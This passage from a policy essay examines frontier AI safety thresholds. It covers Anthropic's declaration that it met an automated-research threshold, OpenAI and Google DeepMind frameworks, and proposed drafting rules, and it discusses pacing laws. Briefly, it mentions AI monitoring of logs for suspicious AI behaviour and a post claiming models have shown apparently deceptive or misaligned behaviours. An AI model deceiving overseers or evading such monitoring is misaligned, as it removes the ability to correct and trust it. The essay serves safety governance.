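Anthropic announced its determination in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Zinner compared the successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it happened. On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had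 previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the future models it expected, not on anything it had seen in its current models.

The day before, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also said the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. The system card is compatible with the filing, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected rate of progress.

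Counting expected progress is sensible for this kind of danger, because benchmark scores lag behind progress and a safety policy that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not discuss publicly.

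The determination was also stronger than the one for Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic only said it could not rule out that the model had passed its biological threshold. The usual commercial reason to deny crossing a threshold is weaker here, because rapid progress may attract investors as well as alarm them. A company selling shares also faces legal risk if it leaves important information out of its filings, which may be why the news appeared first in a filing. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

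### What the determination required

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop development when it meets this threshold. The company plans ambitious research on security and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by 6 October it had completed one of the planned measures, an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, which it tested against the combined results of outside participants in its bug bounties.

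The policy also places stricter duties on Anthropic for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have the report reviewed externally. But in November Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that had crossed it, so it is unclear which model, if any, these duties apply to.

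Anthropic promises to delay development in only two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In November Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were roughly level, so Anthropic would struggle to produce clear evidence of such a lead. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic can choose to pause in other cases, but the policy does not require it to.

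### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This level measures researchers' productivity, so a model could reach it with only a modest effect on the overall pace. The pace test for the Critical level is met when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That is a fivefold acceleration, compared with a twofold one for Anthropic's threshold. To reach that pace in the simple model above, with computing power growing as before, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast, and researchers would have to work 81 times as fast. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far below OpenAI's Critical pace.

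OpenAI also publishes figures that may give earlier warning. *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was higher for monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than for writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). The doubling of the overall share doesn't mean that research became twice as fast, because the remaining tasks can still delay it.

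Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

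The three companies may be progressing at different speeds, or they may be measuring progress differently. Anterola and colleagues propose a common procedure instead of the expected-harm calculation they use for misuse. Evaluators would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its baseline trend and determine whether a new model breaks that trend. This would make the companies' claims easier to compare, but evaluators would need scores for unreleased models as well as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

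## How to write a threshold that keeps its meaning after it is passed

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, then declared in November that it had met the threshold. A company that edits a threshold so soon before crossing it may be correcting a mistake or adjusting the threshold to suit its next model. Outsiders often can't tell which, but careful drafting makes it easier. Older tests and recent crossings support seven drafting rules, though each has drawbacks.

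### Name the dangerous ability and treat scores as evidence

A benchmark can lose its meaning while the danger it was supposed to track remains. A threshold should therefore describe the harmful ability and use test scores only as evidence of it. In 2025, xAI instead made a score on the MASK honesty benchmark the limit.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) classify thresholds by what they measure (risk, capability or computing power) and by their role in regulation. They argue that a capability threshold can be a key trigger for extra safety measures, even though it is not an estimate of risk.

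A threshold that follows this rule can be vague. Because xAI had named a number, everyone could see that its next model exceeded the limit, whereas Anthropic could decide later what it had meant by "significantly help". But a drafter can describe an ability with numbers too. In his essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes the person a model might coach through making a weapon. This person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. He suggests that a "substantial chance" of success could mean more than 10 per cent. These numbers describe the danger rather than a test, so they stay meaningful when a test saturates.

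A drafter can also keep some of the clarity of a pass mark by specifying that a model reaching the stated score is presumed to have the ability unless its developer can show otherwise.

### State the harness, the effort and the human baseline

A rule could apply safeguards to any model that scores at least 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has proposed this, and skill at small puzzle games isn't dangerous, but ARC Prize has published enough results for GPT-6 Astra to show how much such a rule would leave unspecified.

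With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of effort. Nine of the twelve combinations of harness and effort put it over the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could truthfully report 17.5 per cent. Even a company trying to be fair might average the six Standard results and get 44.7 per cent, which would not trigger the safeguards either.

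A safety threshold should be based on the highest score anyone can get within a stated budget, because an attacker will also pick the best settings. That budget needs to be set carefully, because it determines which runs count. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the best adapter run and $26,000 on the best Standard run, so a $20,000 limit would have allowed only the first.

The number of attempts matters as much as the money. An attack that works one time in 20 has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 tries. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and record the version of everything they test.

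Human baselines need the same detail. ARC Prize squares the ratio of the baseline number of actions to the agent's, so an agent that finished every level would score 50 per cent by using about 41 per cent more actions than the baseline, not twice as many. A legislator who read "50 per cent" as "half as good as a person" would underestimate the model.

A fixed protocol can still go out of date. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 per cent with the minimal harness to about 95 per cent with Zeng and colleagues' harness. A developer that had tested only with the minimal harness would have badly underestimated what other people could do with its model. So a threshold needs both a standard protocol for comparing models and a serious attempt to beat the score it gives. If outsiders get a much better result, the developer should have to reassess whether its model has passed the threshold.

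### Fix what a crossing shows and what follows

ARC Prize's statement that saturating its games would not prove AGI is more credible because ARC Prize made it before the scores came in. A developer's safety framework should be equally explicit about what crossing a threshold means, and the developer should also specify in it what it will do in response. Anthropic's November determination did not identify a model, so it was unclear which models were subject to the policy's stricter duties.

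*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that companies should act as if they had made if-then commitments years ago. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause development if AI systems behaved in any of several apparently deceptive or misaligned ways, and says that models have now done, or nearly done, all of them. It concludes that companies should pause, because nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate.

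No company made that promise, and with hindsight it is easy to choose conditions that models have already met. But the post identifies a real gap in many thresholds, which don't specify what happens if nobody knows how to build the required safeguard. Under Karnofsky's example, which covers this case, a developer that can't put the safeguards in place must not release the model or even store it.

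Consequences chosen early can turn out to be wrong. In 2023 Anthropic tied certain protections to self-replication, and it later decided they were the wrong ones. Karnofsky expected many of the tests and safeguards in use when he wrote to look ill-conceived within a year or two.

Setting a standard that safeguards must meet is therefore better than naming particular software. For example, a policy could require that safeguards keep outside experts from getting the dangerous help in 500 hours of trying. OpenAI had set no such standard when it released Astra.

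### Treat "cannot rule out" as a crossing

Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to models whose danger they could not rule out. Thresholds should require this, because otherwise a developer can avoid safeguards by running a test too small to find anything.

The phrase needs a number, though. If a model fails every one of n independent runs, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

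upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all of them failures | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on its hardest simulated network, and the model succeeded every time, which was plenty to show that it could do the task. But a model that failed all 12 runs might still be able to break in about one time in five. A developer that wants to rule out a success rate of 5 per cent needs about 60 runs without a success. It must also choose the number of runs beforehand, or it could keep adding runs and stop when the results suit it.

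Anterola and colleagues' proposed cyber rule reverses the burden of proof. It applies only when a model's success rate is distinguishable from zero, so a small test favours the developer instead of counting against them, as it does under this rule.

Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability. If he is right, a strict version of this rule would eventually cover every strong model and no longer distinguish between them. The safeguards also burden legitimate users, as OpenAI acknowledged when it limited Astra. The rule becomes workable if developers can get out of it by passing a harder or larger test, and if it applies only to sudden, severe harms. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit these harms better than damage that builds up through many small incidents, such as phishing.

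### Set a warning level and test often enough to see it

A warning level gives a developer time to prepare safeguards only if someone runs a test while the score is between the warning level and the threshold. Suppose a company had set a warning level of 25 per cent and a threshold of 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and had tested the best public model every six months from 25 March 2026. With the Standard harness, it would have found that the score rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September, passing both levels between tests.

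| Testing schedule | Company sees the warning | Company sees the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 25 September | 25 September |
| Every month | 25 July | 25 September |
| Each new model at release | 24 July | 2 September |

On the six-monthly schedule, the company would have learned of both the warning and the crossing 23 days after the crossing. With monthly tests, it would have learned of the warning in time, but still learned of the crossing 23 days late. Only testing each new model would have caught both promptly, and it would have given 40 days' notice. A developer can do better with its own models by testing them during training.

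Whether 40 days is enough depends on how long the safeguards take to build. OpenAI needed 27 days between its first warning about Astra and the model's release, and it already had safeguards from the level below. The same reasoning helps a company choose the warning level. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours and the warning level is 40 hours. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 to 160 hours takes about 7.2 months. A company that tests every six months might discover that a model has passed the warning level with only 1.2 months left, while one that tests monthly would have at least 6.2.

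Early warnings produce false alarms, and people learn to ignore warnings that are often false. The duties at the warning level should therefore be easy to carry out, such as closer testing and starting work on the safeguards. In August OpenAI went further and tightened security because of what it called "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. The final rating three weeks later justified that decision, but a company that had to stop work at every preliminary sign would have a strong reason not to look for such signs.

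### Separate the decision from the check

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should "be permitted to police and regulate itself". He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That is a good reason to want someone outside the company to check how Anthropic carries out the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

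METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold shows that a checker can add details missing from the public report. Readers of that report could not have known that "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.97.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law requiring companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and a White House accord on superintelligence calls for similar steps across the industry.

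Embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and may have to keep most of what they learn secret, as METR did. There is also a case for letting the developer decide first, because it knows its model best and can act within hours. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after it reached them, and an outside panel probably would not have been faster.

The developer should therefore decide first, and the checker should publish its own conclusion, even if that is only "agree", "disagree" or "cannot tell". Under the policy, the stricter view should apply while they disagree. This gives the checker some power without requiring it to reveal secrets. It will not stop a company that is willing to ignore its own policy. Karnofsky thought voluntary promises were unlikely to keep risks low for long, and that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate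 themselves.

### Plan for the next test and the next draft

When Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, OpenAI had to assemble 20 newer flaws before it could learn more. It did this quickly because new software flaws become public all the time. A team that needs new laboratory trials with volunteers could take many months. A drafter should therefore say when to retire a test, for example once it can't rule out the capability in two successive models, and who must have a harder one ready by then.

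If a policy names the next test, developers may start training for it. The policy can instead name the organisation responsible and the type of task but keep the tasks private. Evaluators should also run the old and new tests side by side on at least two models. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker model or a harder test.

A ban on policy changes would preserve mistakes like Anthropic's early replication threshold. But Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to apply it, which a notice period would have prevented. Under a fair procedure, a company could tighten its policy at once but would have to wait, say, 90 days before loosening it, and could never apply the looser version to a model already in training. The company should also publish how its last few models would have been rated under both versions, so that readers can see whether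 the new one permits anything the old one prohibited.

### A weak threshold rewritten

Here is an invented threshold in the style of several real ones: "We will apply appropriate safeguards to models that could significantly help attackers carry out serious cyberattacks." The table gives a full version.

| Field | New text |
|---|---|
| Ability | The model breaks into and takes control of a company network, without human help. The network has current commercial defences and no deliberately planted flaw. |
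| Level | It succeeds in at least one attempt in 20. |
| Evidence | Evaluators make 60 runs on each of three private simulated networks. |
| Conditions | Safeguards are off. Evaluators use the highest reasoning effort, the best harness they or an outside team can build, and up to 100 million tokens per run. |
| Human baseline | Five professional security testers each spend 40 hours on every network. The company publishes their results beside the model's. |
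| Warning level | The model completes half the steps on one of the three networks, or all the steps on an easier one. |
| Crossing | Evaluators can't show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is below 5 per cent on every network. |
| What it shows | The model may be able to do this when nobody is defending the network. It does not show that a member of the public could get past the safeguards, or that the model would attack unprompted. |
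| Consequence | The company monitors all internal use with tools from the same day. It gives the public no access until outside experts, with 500 hours to try, fail to get such an attack from the model. If no safeguard achieves this, it does not release the model. |
| Decision and check | A named officer decides within seven days. An outside evaluator publishes its own conclusion, and the stricter one applies. |
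| Timing | Evaluators test each new model before staff use it widely, and again after any change likely to make it more capable. |
| Next test | The outside evaluator has harder networks ready before two successive models cross. |
| Changes | Stricter text applies at once. Looser text applies after 90 days, and never to a model already in training. |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the institute's network, so it would cross this threshold at once if one of the three networks were equally hard. A model that failed 12 runs on each network would also count as having crossed, until the evaluators had completed the other 48 runs and found no success.

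The chosen numbers are debatable. Even one success in 20 attempts could be enough for an attacker, who could afford to try many times because the institute's fastest successful run cost only about $50. The 60 runs show what a model can do on these three networks, but only suggest what it can do elsewhere. Real networks also have security staff, who make attacks harder, and employees whom an attacker can trick, which makes attacks easier. But critics can now object to a particular number and propose another, which they couldn't do when the threshold used the word "significantly".

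### Fixed lines or judgement

Drafters disagree most about how much to settle in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards judgement. OpenAI now relies more on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a particular activity is safe, and Anthropic relies more on risk reports.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this to fail. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. He adds that a review before release misses earlier dangers, such as the theft of a company's research methods, and that rivals would find a promise to stop later harder to believe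 than a sacrifice made today.

He prefers temporary rules that leave little to argue about. One would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Another would cap the computing budget for such research, perhaps at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026.

Fixed thresholds become outdated, however. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a limit on computing power set below the level of the leading models is the most cautious but may burden harmless models, while a limit above that level leaves out models that may already be dangerous. As developers train larger models, a limit that started above the leading models ends up below them, without anyone having decided that it should. The paper therefore considers computing power most useful as an initial filter.

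A company's judgement can also be stricter than the text of its threshold. OpenAI rated Astra Critical although one browser and one operating system were arguably not "many" systems. Fixed limits are easier to evade than their supporters suggest, but they do make evasion visible. xAI, for example, released a model that was over its limit and argued that the limit didn't matter.

Westover agrees that, ideally, a competent organisation would weigh everything and decide how much AI research is safe at any given time, but he rejects this approach because he thinks nobody could agree on it or put it into law. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real reviewers would be skilled and independent enough. The evidence so far is mixed. METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's assessment, which counts in favour of outside review, but developers kept the final say over the biological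 and cyber safeguards.

Given that record, fixed thresholds should determine when a duty begins and what happens by default, while judgement should determine whether a developer has done enough to lift the restriction. Judgement can also add restrictions below the threshold, but should not waive them above it. Some harmless models will be delayed while their developers make the case for lifting the restriction. That delay is acceptable for thresholds on catastrophic harm, but probably not for those on lesser harms.

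### Shared limits and waiting periods

A company that keeps a strict threshold may fall behind one that doesn't. Karnofsky therefore accepted escape clauses, which let a developer stop complying if a rival without such a policy is close to building a more capable model. When several companies are roughly level, such a clause could apply almost permanently. Rules that apply to all developers would remove the need for it, and in late 2026 the heads of both leading companies proposed such rules.

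OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes OpenAI's two principles in full: the limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI would tie the first threshold to people's ability to keep monitoring AI systems. OpenAI leaves open where that threshold should be, who would check compliance and how to treat a company that broke the rules.

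A limit that rises only when developers prove something still restricts them until they do, so Downes is too harsh in thinking that the proposal amounts to having no limits. But the proposal lacks most of the fields in the table above, and its human baseline could undermine it. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman says the limits can increase "as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, each new model would raise the limit for the next.

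OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures come from a dataset of its own internal source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the logarithmic scale. If the scale uses natural logarithms, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations. Other companies can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's code, so a shared limit would need a shared text that no model has trained on.

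In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its own curve. He calls this measure an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first phase of training. That would make it useful as a warning level. He is more doubtful about basing a limit on it, and it leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning.

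Amodei's proposal is more concrete. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that capabilities must advance more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His second essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

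METR's doubling time gives a rough idea of what such waits achieve. If progress were smooth, a company's newest model would be ahead of the one it could use for research by the following factors:

| Wait | Source | Newest model's time horizon, compared with the usable one |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's voluntary rule | 1.1 times |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal for a law | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
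| Six months | Westover | 3.2 times |

The voluntary wait changes very little by this measure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it far too short. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. A wait is also supposed to give people time to examine a new model. METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

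The wording of the voluntary rule also leaves gaps, because Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier of capabilities" and which research is "aimed at" improving later models, and the rule applies only to those. A rule covering every model that uses more computing power in training than the last one, or scores higher on a named index, would leave less to interpret. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step. Anthropic has separately postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but no threshold required the delay.

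A law could also weaken the incentive California's rules give companies to keep thresholds vague. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says a company that complies with them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Under such a law, a vague threshold would protect a company less, because a court could still ask whether the company had taken reasonable care.
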